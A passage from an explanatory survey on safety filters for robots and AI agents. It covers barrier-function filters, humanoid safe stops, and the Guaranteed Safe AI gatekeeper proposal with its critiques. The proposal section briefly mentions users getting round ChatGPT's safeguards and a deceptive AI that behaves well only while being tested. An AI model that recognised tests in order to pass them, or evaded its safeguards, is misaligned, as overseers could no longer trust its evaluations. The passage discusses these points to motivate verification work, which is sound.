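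In simulation, the robot completed its task without entering a hazardous region in 81.4% of runs with the new method, compared with 51.7% with ordinary obstacle avoidance. These averages include tasks that were safe to begin with, where both methods nearly always succeeded. On the three tasks with a preventable hazard, the new method succeeded in about 66% of runs and ordinary obstacle avoidance in about 3%.

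The method correctly rejected all 96 runs of tasks it should refuse and wrongly rejected none of the 183 other runs. It wrongly rejected 141 of those 183 when the model got a written description of the scene instead of a picture and didn't have the researchers' structured set of functions for reporting hazards. The 96 correct rejections came from only three kinds of task, so they don't show how well the method would recognise other dangerous requests.

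In a preliminary test with the structured functions, GPT-4o, the model used in the experiments, missed 7.5% of hazards, GPT-6 missed 3.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 missed 10.8%. The functions didn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% of hazards with an ordinary prompt and 23.6% with the functions. A manufacturer that replaces the model or changes the prompt therefore has to measure the rate of missed hazards again.

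The robot takes its picture before it starts moving, so it won't avoid a laptop that someone puts down later. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, which keeps updating its rules from new images and enforces them with barrier functions. Its guarantees account for errors in perception. But Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out that CORE's hazard regions don't depend on the task, so it would treat a robot carrying coffee and one carrying a toy block the same way.

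### Who should state the constraints

The main argument for letting users state constraints is that they know things the manufacturer can't. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a nurse who wants a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed and a homeowner who doesn't want a vacuum robot to go under a standing desk. No expert could have listed every such rule before the sale, and a vacuum robot that avoided every desk would leave a lot of floor uncleaned.

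Experts know about hazards that users overlook. For example, a parent may not think about where a mug will stand after the robot leaves. Experts can also test a fixed rule once for all customers, and a user can't weaken it through a careless or malicious request. But fixed rules miss any hazard the experts didn't think of, which is Obi and colleagues' main objection to relying on such rules.

A manufacturer can combine fixed constraints with users' own if users can add constraints but not remove the fixed ones. The robot then has to stay in the states that both sets allow, so a mistranslated request can't switch off the half-metre rule. Feng and colleagues' filter works this way, adding the user's rules to its basic protection against collisions. Users would still need a way to cancel their own rules, for example when the baby has moved to another room.

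Adding constraints can cause harm too. If the robot mistakes the hallway for the nursery, it may refuse to leave the kitchen, which is dangerous when it is carrying emergency medication. An added rule may also leave the robot with no permitted action. The robot should therefore check a new rule against the fixed rules before accepting it and, if they conflict, ask the user.

### An entry for translation in the risk budget

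The tea robot's risk budget did not include the chance that its formal constraint was wrong. The budget's three entries added up to 1.7% per trip, and the robot's owner accepts 2%. That leaves 0.3% for the chance that the robot acts on a mistranslated instruction.

A robot can reduce this chance by asking for help when it is unsure. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the model answers several times, and conformal prediction turns the answers into a set of plausible next symbols. If the set contains more than one symbol, a second model narrows it down, and the user chooses if that isn't enough. The method translated about 99% of new instructions correctly and asked the user in 0.378% of cases. But if the remaining 1% were all wrong formulas that the robot acted on, the error rate would be more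 than three times the available 0.3%.

Another method withholds doubtful translations. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, give each translation a suspicion score based on two checks. One translates the formula back into ordinary language and has a language model compare it with the original instruction. The other repeats the translation several times and measures how often the results agree. The robot accepts a translation only if its score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers use n instructions with known correct formulas and make sure that

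(wrong translations accepted + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted chance that a translation is both wrong and accepted. For α = 0.3%, this takes at least 333 instructions with no wrong translation accepted.

As with other conformal methods, the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, but the risk budget requires 95% confidence in all its entries together. With four entries, each may use a quarter of the permitted 5%. By the formula for clean runs, the manufacturer must then fix the threshold and test it on 1,459 new instructions without accepting a wrong translation. The other three entries also need about 7% more runs than before.

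A strict limit is practical only if the score separates right from wrong translations. Suppose a translator is wrong 10% of the time and the limit α is 0.3%. The robot could accept 90.3% of instructions with a perfect score, but only 3% with a score no better than chance. When the language model GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, the repetition check gave a wrong translation a higher score than a correct one about 66% of the time, and the back-translation check did so about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Both checks reached about 87% with a different model and a logic that describes spatial relations.

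Neither check detects wrong grounding. The formula for the nursery translates back correctly even if the robot has linked the word "nursery" to the study. Grounding errors need their own entry, and engineers could measure them by having people in many homes name objects and rooms and checking which ones the robot picks out.

Missing hazards are the hardest of the three to measure, because the test needs a complete list of hazards. GPT-4o's 7.5% miss rate covers only the hazards that Sosa Guzmán and colleagues had listed. A manufacturer could have several safety experts inspect the same homes separately and count the hazards each finds that the others missed. It could also investigate every injury and near miss, including those in which the robot satisfied all its constraints. If a toddler is scalded by pulling over a mug that the robot has just delivered, the manufacturer can add a rule about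 where to put mugs, but that can only prevent later injuries.

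## Whether the safety filter works on a real machine

Even with the right constraint, a safety filter on a real robot has to cope with inaccurate position estimates from its cameras and delays in its computer's response. The proof behind a barrier function assumes an accurate model of the robot's dynamics, bounded disturbances, a correct estimate of its state, an available safe action and frequent checks. All of these are harder to ensure for robots driven by vision-language-action models, which work among objects that nobody has modelled in advance. Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier functions to such robots and measured how many collisions remain, mostly in simulation.

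### A filter for a vision-language-action model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing model without retraining it. Suppose the robot has to put a bowl on a cabinet and a milk carton is in the way. AEGIS proceeds in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at a picture of the scene, reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot.
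2. An object detector finds the carton in the picture and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points. The computer discards stray points and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere.
4. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program changes each action as little as possible while keeping dh/dt ≥ −10h.

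To calculate the gap, the computer places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the carton's ellipsoid. It keeps turning the plane as the arm moves so that this distance stays close to the true gap. When the gripper is 5 centimetres from the carton, the condition allows it to approach at up to 0.5 metres per second.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, in 1,600 simulated runs. Each of the 16 tasks had an obstacle either close to the target object or in the arm's path.

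| Permitted gripper movement | Collision-free runs, without → with AEGIS | Completed tasks, without → with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

Task success rose because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its view or path. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, later ran the AEGIS code with a different vision-language model and got nearly the same result, with collisions in 30.75% of runs. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, but they show those results in a video and give no counts.

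### What the proof covers

The theorem for AEGIS guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. The robot still collided in about three runs out of ten.

Hu and colleagues plot h during a run and show that it stays positive. But the computer calculates h from its own estimate of the carton's shape, so a positive value shows only that the quadratic program worked, not that the whole carton is inside the ellipsoid. AEGIS can leave part of an object outside the ellipsoid because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which may include the neck of a bottle.

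The correction is proved safe only for the geometry it is given, and that geometry comes from neural networks that nobody has verified. A manufacturer can check the quadratic program once but has to measure how often those networks are wrong.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and add that unguarded parts of the arm sometimes hit things. Agarwal's experiments suggest that perception accounts for a smaller share. With a filter that guarded only the gripper, the robot had collisions in 31.3% of runs with stationary obstacles. Giving the filter exact shapes and positions from the simulator lowered the rate to 21.9%, a reduction of less than a third. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well lowered the rate to 14.4%.

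Several causes remain even then. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. The filter also controls only the gripper's movement. A separate controller decides how the joints produce that movement, so the filter has to predict where the forearm will go. The measure is also strict, since it counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 millimetre, even if the robot never touched it.

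### Moving hazards

AEGIS examines the scene once, before the robot starts. If someone then moves the carton, the filter keeps the robot away from the carton's old position instead of its new one. Running a vision-language model at every step would take too long.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the information from the robot's own policy. A vision-language-action model contains many *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of an image affect the next action. In π0.5, one head mostly concentrates on the object the robot is about to grasp or the place where it will put that object. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step and treats every other object as an obstacle. A separate network tracks where the objects are.

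KNOWS was compared with a filter that received the obstacle's exact outline at the start of the run but never updated it. With moving obstacles, collisions occurred in about 76% of simulated runs without a filter, 71% with the fixed outline and 27% with KNOWS, averaged over four groups of tasks. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed outline, with collisions in 27% of runs compared with 21%.

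KNOWS can also fail when the attention head gives two objects similar scores. The filter then treats both as obstacles and steers the gripper away from the object it is supposed to pick up. Park and colleagues selected the head from only four runs, and they expect a weaker policy to give a less reliable signal.

Agarwal's filter builds on AEGIS. It uses five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows the obstacle by tracking small patches of the camera image, which takes much less computation than running the detector again. In six simulated conditions, one with a stationary obstacle and five with a moving one, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, while AEGIS reduced them to 35.7%. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, compared with 44.9% for AEGIS, but this difference between the two filters was not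 statistically significant.

| | AEGIS | KNOWS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded parts | Gripper | Gripper | Gripper, wrist and forearm |
| Obstacles | One named object | Everything except the target | One named object |
| Position updates | None | Every 0.05 seconds | Every 0.25 seconds |
| Tests on a real arm | Two tasks, shown in a video | None | 16 runs with the filter, 16 without |

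The tracking assumes that the obstacle slides at a constant height without turning much, so it could lose track of a glass that someone picks up. In six of 624 simulated runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter protected that object instead of the right one. The average collision rate hardly changed, so a manufacturer checking only the average would have missed these errors.

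A small real robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. This is the best real-world evidence for any of the three filters, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. However, with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could be as high as about 42%, at 95% confidence.

### Adding a margin for perception error

A filter can work with imperfect perception if it has a bound on the error. When Agarwal moved the obstacle's ellipsoid 2.5 centimetres from its fitted position, the filter still prevented 92% as many collisions as before. At 5 centimetres, it prevented 73% as many. The error in the ellipsoid's centre was typically about 2 centimetres for stationary obstacles and about 5 centimetres for a moving one.

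Dean, Taylor and colleagues proposed *measurement-robust barrier functions* in 2020, which build the largest possible measurement error into the barrier condition. Suppose the tea robot's camera can misplace the person by up to 0.1 metres in any direction. At a measured distance of 1 metre, with α = 1 per second, the filter subtracts this error from the measured h of 0.5 metres, as before.

The person's direction is uncertain too, by about 6 degrees. A robot that appears to be passing exactly sideways at 1 metre per second could really be approaching at 0.1 metres per second. The faster the robot moves, the more this matters, so the condition has to include its total speed ‖u‖:

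approach speed + 0.1‖u‖ ≤ α(h − 0.1)

At a total speed of 1 metre per second, the permitted approach speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second.

This solves only part of the problem, because engineers still have to supply the maximum error. They can measure it in repeated runs, as they do for the perception entry in the risk budget. But if the detector picks the wrong object, the error could be a metre, and a margin that wide would put most of a table off limits. If the detector misses an object, the filter has no h to correct. Agarwal leaves error bounds to future work.

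### When the filter has no solution

Wider margins also make it more likely that no action meets all the constraints. Suppose the gripper reaches between a glass and a vase with 1 centimetre to spare on each side, and a new measurement places both objects 2 centimetres closer to it. Both values of h are now −1 centimetre. With α = 10 per second, the filter requires the gripper to move away from each object at at least 10 centimetres per second. The gripper can't move left and right at once, and moving straight back doesn't satisfy either constraint.

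AEGIS avoids conflicts between constraints by considering only one obstacle, so it may protect the vase and hit the glass. KNOWS makes an emergency stop when its quadratic program has no solution. When the constraints conflict, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action, so it stops protecting the obstacle. Agarwal acknowledges that this is not a certified fallback and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

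Stopping is the better choice for an arm among stationary objects. But if nothing in the scene changes, the program may remain unsolvable and the robot may never finish its task.

A robot can also get stuck even when the program has a solution, as when the tea robot stands still in front of a person in the hallway. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided a collision but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the wrist and forearm guarded. Part of this increase was unavoidable because the unfiltered robot rarely avoided a collision, so few of its runs could fall into this category. Among collision-free runs, the robot finished the task in 91% without a filter and 71% with one. The runs that the unfiltered robot got through without a collision were probably the easier ones, so this comparison also exaggerates the filter's effect.

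Agarwal doesn't report how many of these robots were stuck in front of an obstacle. Others may have run out of time, or failed because the filter had moved them into an unfamiliar position.

### Corrections that confuse the policy

A safety filter can itself cause distribution shift. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the policy's training data. The policy then behaved erratically and couldn't return to the task.

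The policy also adds to the problem by planning several actions at once. In Agarwal's setup, it plans ten actions at a time, covering half a second. If the filter pushes the arm 3 centimetres to the side during the first two actions, the other eight are still based on the original path. The filter corrected about a quarter of all actions, so this could happen often.

Long tasks give a safety filter more chances to disrupt the policy. On the longest group of tasks, AEGIS lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could rotate, but raised it from 35.8% to 43.8% when the gripper could only change position. KNOWS lowered success on the same group with both stationary and moving obstacles, from 63.5% to 45.5% when they moved.

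Agarwal also found that a change to the policy can do harm only when the filter is on. A faster version of π0.5 did about as well as the original in unfiltered runs with moving obstacles, but its success rate was about 4 percentage points lower than the original's with the filter on. This is another reason to test with the filter on, even after a small change meant only to save computing time.

The barrier proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it holds even if the policy behaves erratically. But the robot could still drop the bowl, which the barrier function doesn't prevent. Hu and colleagues suggest training policies on the unusual states that filters produce. Agarwal proposes feeding the policy the filter's changes to its actions so that it can replan.

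### Solver errors and deadlines

KNOWS and Agarwal's filter both use OSQP, a program that improves an approximate answer until the remaining error is below a set tolerance. The filtered action may therefore violate the barrier condition slightly. If h falls 1 millimetre per second faster than the condition allows, and α is 10 per second, h can drop at most 0.1 millimetres below zero, which a small margin covers.

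A missing answer is more dangerous. If the solver runs out of time or reports an error, the software around it has to detect the failure and switch to a fallback controller. Otherwise, it might send the robot the result of an unfinished calculation.

KNOWS has 50 milliseconds to compute each step and takes 49.3 on average, on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. Some steps therefore probably took too long. Agarwal's quadratic program finished within 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps on a laptop. But at 20 steps per second, a slower step comes up about every five seconds, so a safety argument also needs a limit on how long the slowest step can take.

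How old the position data is matters more than how fast the solver runs. Agarwal's filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. The simulated obstacles moved at 5 centimetres per second, so they covered just over a centimetre between updates. A hand moving at 1 metre per second would cover 25 centimetres. None of these filters has been shown to protect a person who reaches into the workspace.

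### Whether a safe stop exists

When a filter fails, an arm bolted to a table can usually stop and hold its position. Mantis Robotics (2026) says in a press release that its MR-1 arm, which operates without a fence, detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, is certified under two industrial safety standards.

A walking robot needs power and a working balance controller to stand still, so it falls over if someone cuts its power. Ordinary machine safety is based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the *fail-passive gap* in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

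Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much existing methods could do. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, covers the open side of the cell. If someone breaks a beam, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop signal by radio. An ordinary computer on the robot receives the signal, and the walking controller then has to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

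Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the certified part of this chain. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the parts that detect the emergency and decide to stop have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. That design cuts the power with two switches, whose reliability is also known. The humanoid needs its balance controller instead of those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for that controller. The cell as a whole therefore has no certified safety level.

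To use the Simplex architecture on a humanoid, researchers have to use machine learning for both the fallback controller and the safety envelope. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the *safe-stoppable envelope* as the set of states from which the fallback can reliably bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. A neural network learns to recognise these states. Ding and colleagues point out that such methods give a probability of stopping safely rather than a guarantee that an inspector could certify.

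*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a decision about what to do when stopping is no longer possible. One network estimates the probability that the robot can stop without falling, based on earlier attempts. Another estimates the danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If both estimates have indicated over the last few readings that a stop is possible, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise, its joints switch to a damped mode that resists movement, and it falls.

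In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second and less often at higher speeds. The two networks approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of the stops they approved would have succeeded.

If those two figures refer to the same starting states, the networks wrongly approved only about 250 stops but rejected about 60,000 that would have worked, roughly a third of the total. That caution makes sense if a failed attempt to stop is much worse than a damped fall. But for someone standing next to the robot, the damped fall may be more dangerous. The method doesn't account for where people are, and Long and colleagues leave the design of a better fall to others.

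In a separate simulated test, Long and colleagues gave the stop command close to the riskiest moment of 59 different movements. The robot failed in 9 of 510 attempts on movements with low danger scores and in 45 of 50 attempts on those with high scores. A robot could use this score to avoid movements from which it can't stop, but it would have to give up some running and fast turns.

In Mint, John Keilman describes how three manufacturers approach safety. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid will collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels and keeps the battery and electronics in the base so that the robots don't tip over. Agility Robotics' humanoids already work in a car-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage.

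### Standards for robots that balance

Existing safety standards don't cover a humanoid in a factory. According to a project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry.

The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to close this gap. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026, a committee was reviewing a draft. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and that they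 aimed to publish the standard around May 2028.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, so it won't cover a humanoid that serves tea in a home. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as the one for personal care robots. Engineers also have to agree on how to test humanoids. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarises a report in which a study group at IEEE, an engineering association, calls for new ways to test stability and falls.

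### What a certified computer adds

A safety filter stops working if the computer running it crashes. Functional-safety standards therefore limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At the level called SIL 3, the limit is one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The standards also set rules for developing the hardware and software, because design errors can't be predicted from the failure rates of the parts.

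In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer called IGX Thor with safety software. NVIDIA says the computer includes a "safety island" that is physically separate from the processors that run the AI and has its own power, clock and connections. The company calls the island "SIL 3 capable" and says two German inspection companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed that it complies with safety standards.

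These are a vendor's claims about a new product. "Capable" means a robot maker can use the part in a function that meets SIL 3, but must still have the whole function assessed. In June, NVIDIA was offering the core software as an early release and said its robotics middleware was not yet meant for safety applications. The company also helps write ISO 25785-1 and leads work on one of the main functional-safety standards, and it has a commercial interest in what they require.

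A certified computer could still be useful for the tea robot. Agarwal's quadratic program takes about 2 milliseconds to solve on an ordinary processor, so a program of that size could plausibly run on a safety island. The risk budget would then include a well-supported figure for computer failures. At the SIL 3 limit, the chance of a dangerous failure during a one-minute trip is about two in a billion.

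The budget's entry for perception errors is 0.5% per trip, about three million times as high. Certifying the computer doesn't reduce that figure, because a neural network can still give a working computer the wrong position for the person. If the network mistakes a coat on a hook for the person in the hallway, the certified filter will keep the tea half a metre away from the coat, but not necessarily from the person.

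## Whether the approach extends to AI agents in general

An AI agent that manages files is also a taskable system, and formal constraints may work better for it than for the tea robot. The agent can look up which files exist and who owns them, whereas the robot's safety filter depends on cameras that can mistake a coat for a person. Some researchers want to go much further and require a quantitative safety guarantee for any AI system above a certain level of capability or risk.

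### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach of this kind, which adds three components to an AI system. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* uses the world model to check whether the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification.

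The verifier then produces a guarantee, which may be a proof that a violation never happens in the model or an upper bound on its probability. A weaker guarantee is an estimate of such a bound that gets closer to the correct value with more computing time.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because nothing it produces takes effect until the verifier has approved it. A robot's safety filter works on the same principle, but the proposal requires much more. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, whereas a robot's filter may predict only a few seconds ahead.

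Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2. A robot's barrier function belongs at level 3, with other hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics.

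They give several reasons why tests are not enough. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Conditions can also change after the test. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

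The paper also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the case for better models more than the case for proofs, since bridge engineers rely on estimates and generous safety margins.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Dickson, who pointed out that the proof for the Mars lander's software didn't cover the landing, doubts that strong guarantees are possible for the most serious threats from AI. He argues that a proof would apply only to a simplified model of the world, and that engineers couldn't measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For example, they would have to simulate an entire human body to prove that a virus is harmless.

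Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered him within a year in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is *sound*, meaning that every statement in it is true. A model containing only the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. The symbolic controller for the robot arm used the same idea by listing every cell the arm might reach.

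Ammann suggests comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone, so the test doesn't need to simulate the rest of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Ammann's reply answers the claim that a proof needs complete knowledge. But a sound model can be useless if it allows for too much, such as people walking faster than the tea robot can reverse. The virus test covers only infection, but a DNA sequence could also do harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin. Ammann says the wider system of defences she would build on this test is too hard for current technology.

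Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes something simpler in a comment on her post. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine would not need a model of the human body, and a program could check exactly whether a sequence is on the list. The board would still have to use expert judgement to decide which sequences are safe.

The original paper has two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

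(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. For the tea robot's 600-step trip, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a guarantee of only 55%. Getting to 98% requires an error rate of about 1 in 30,000. Someone has to establish that rate, and for a model of people and homes this would largely mean testing, with the same doubts about whether the tests resemble later use.

The other reply is that an AI system is seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This is less convincing because a system may predict the world well without giving engineers a model they can inspect. It could also do great damage by accident, or with a plan that works one time in ten.

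### Whether the proposal only moves the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the difficulty into the world model, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend that time analysing the threats directly. He also argues that a neural network contains far too many numbers, called weights, for verification tools to handle.

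The point about weights doesn't undermine this proposal. Ammann largely agrees with that point, but says the guarantees aren't about the large AI model itself. Omohundro explains that the AI system would have to supply a proof with each solution. A small program he calls a gatekeeper would check the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and would block the solution if the proof failed.

The objection about the world model is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because a regulator who reads the tea robot's model can notice that it leaves out wet floors, an omission that is much harder to find in a trained network. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and it remains an open question whether formal modelling finds more dangers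 than the same effort spent on threat analysis.

In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates change the scope of their claims, discussing closed and well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible but the urgent need for guarantees on AI when they argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter finds this unfair because the paper had appeared less than a year earlier.

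The complaint about scope has some merit. Ammann herself considers the method unsuitable for chatbots, and less suitable where results depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Yet the paper's examples include a household robot that brings people things and moves safely around them, which is a difficult case by her test. The paper's one-sentence description of the robot's world model mentions the variety of homes and the constraints on the robot, but not how people behave.

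The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can check the model while the system runs. The same critic overlooks this in saying that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system to take over when observations contradict the model, much as one does in the Simplex architecture.

### How the ARIA programme changed

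Ammann also directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The programme started in 2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper.

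ARIA revised the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on such a workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Because AI had progressed faster than expected, ARIA also cancelled the programme's machine-learning section and moved £18 million from it to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

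The first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal proofs have a good record. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. One of the verified components was seL4, the core of an operating system. Such proofs for large programs have taken a great deal of work, and ARIA hopes AI agents can now do most of it.

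ARIA attributes the revision to politics and the pace of AI, so it isn't evidence that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But the programme now starts with software, where the sceptics have the fewest objections. Dickson's doubts concern physical systems rather than software, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The critic in the comments says that better software security would be welcome but isn't really an AI safety plan. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that a hostile state could steal a powerful AI model from a developer with weak security.

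Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. If a specification doesn't match what its users intend, a faster prover will only produce more proofs of the wrong properties. ARIA still lists robots operating among people as a possible later application.

### An agent that tidies a shared folder

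Software agents act mainly through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs, such as to move a file, send an email or make a payment. The design for robots applies to these agents fairly directly. The state is the agent's files, accounts, permissions and conversation so far. The actions are tool calls, and the filter checks each one before it takes effect.

Ramnauth and colleagues express this in the notation of control engineering. If x is the state, u the action and ξ (xi) anything the agent doesn't control, then f(x, u, ξ) is the next state. With E as the safety envelope, the filter permits the actions

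{u : f(x, u, ξ) is in E for every possible ξ}

They contrast this with moderation systems that check an answer after the model has written it. Detecting a violation at that point may be useful for a chatbot, which can still withhold the answer, but it is too late if an agent has already deleted a file.

Suppose Ana tells an agent, "Tidy our project folder, but don't delete anyone else's files." She shares the folder with Ben. The basic rule is

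□ (the agent deletes file f → Ana owns f)

The rule applies to the agent's own actions because Ben may delete his files himself in the meantime. Checking only the calls named "delete" would not be enough, though, as some of the agent's proposals show:

| Proposed call | What the filter looks up | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move Ana's notes to the archive | The owner, and whether the name is free there | Allow |
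| Delete Ben's old budget | The owner | Block |
| Save Ana's draft under a name that Ben's file already has | The existing file and its owner | Block, because it would overwrite Ben's file |
| Delete a folder of photos | The owner of every file inside | Block if any photo is Ben's |
| Move Ben's budget to a folder that empties itself every night | The deletion rules of that folder | Block |
| Run a clean-up script | No record shows everything the script will do | Block, or run it from an account that can't delete Ben's files |

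The filter needs a safety envelope as well as a rule, as the example of the folder that empties itself shows. Right after the agent moves Ben's budget into that folder, the file still exists, so the agent hasn't broken the rule. But the file will be gone by morning unless someone moves it back.

The proof uses the same induction as for a robot. No call that the filter permits deletes one of Ben's files or moves it somewhere it will be deleted later, so no sequence of permitted calls does either. The proof assumes that every change the agent makes goes through the filter, that the storage system works as documented, and that its ownership records are correct.

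It also assumes that nothing changes between the check and the action. Ben might save a new file under the same name in the half second after the filter looks up the owner. A robot needs a wider safety margin to allow for such delays, but the storage system can solve the problem exactly by deleting the file only if it is still the version that the filter checked.

The fallback is also simpler than a robot's. When the filter blocks a call, the folder stays as it is, and the agent can ask Ana what to do. But stopping isn't safe for every software agent, such as one that has switched off a hospital's old server and not yet started the new one.

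Even if the proof is correct, the rule may not match what Ana meant. If she uploaded the photos from Ben's phone, the storage system lists her as their owner, and the filter lets the agent delete them. This is the same kind of grounding error as a robot mistaking the study for the nursery.

### Rules that a program can check exactly

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens as a result. Many useful rules for software agents need only this kind of check. The filter can keep an agent inside one folder by finding the real location behind every shortcut and comparing it with the permitted one. It can prevent leaks through sharing by blocking any call that gives a new person access.

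Spending limits are checkable too, and they resemble barrier functions. Suppose an agent with a £200 limit has spent £150 and has an unpaid order for £30. The amount left, h, is £20. The filter can allow a purchase of £15 because h stays above zero, but a subscription at £15 a month would exceed the limit in the second month. The filter therefore has to count every payment that the agent can no longer cancel.

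Harm is different because it depends on what happens afterwards. If the agent deletes one of Ana's own spreadsheets, it obeys her rule, but it may harm Ben if his report takes its figures from that spreadsheet. A programmer can add a rule against deleting files that other files refer to. That rule wouldn't help if Ben had been reading the spreadsheet out in a weekly meeting, because the storage system has no record of that.

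A program can't determine intent from a call either. An agent that sends a customer list to an outside address may be helping an auditor or leaking the list, and the call is the same in both cases. The filter can instead check whether the address is on an approved list, like Omohundro's list for DNA.

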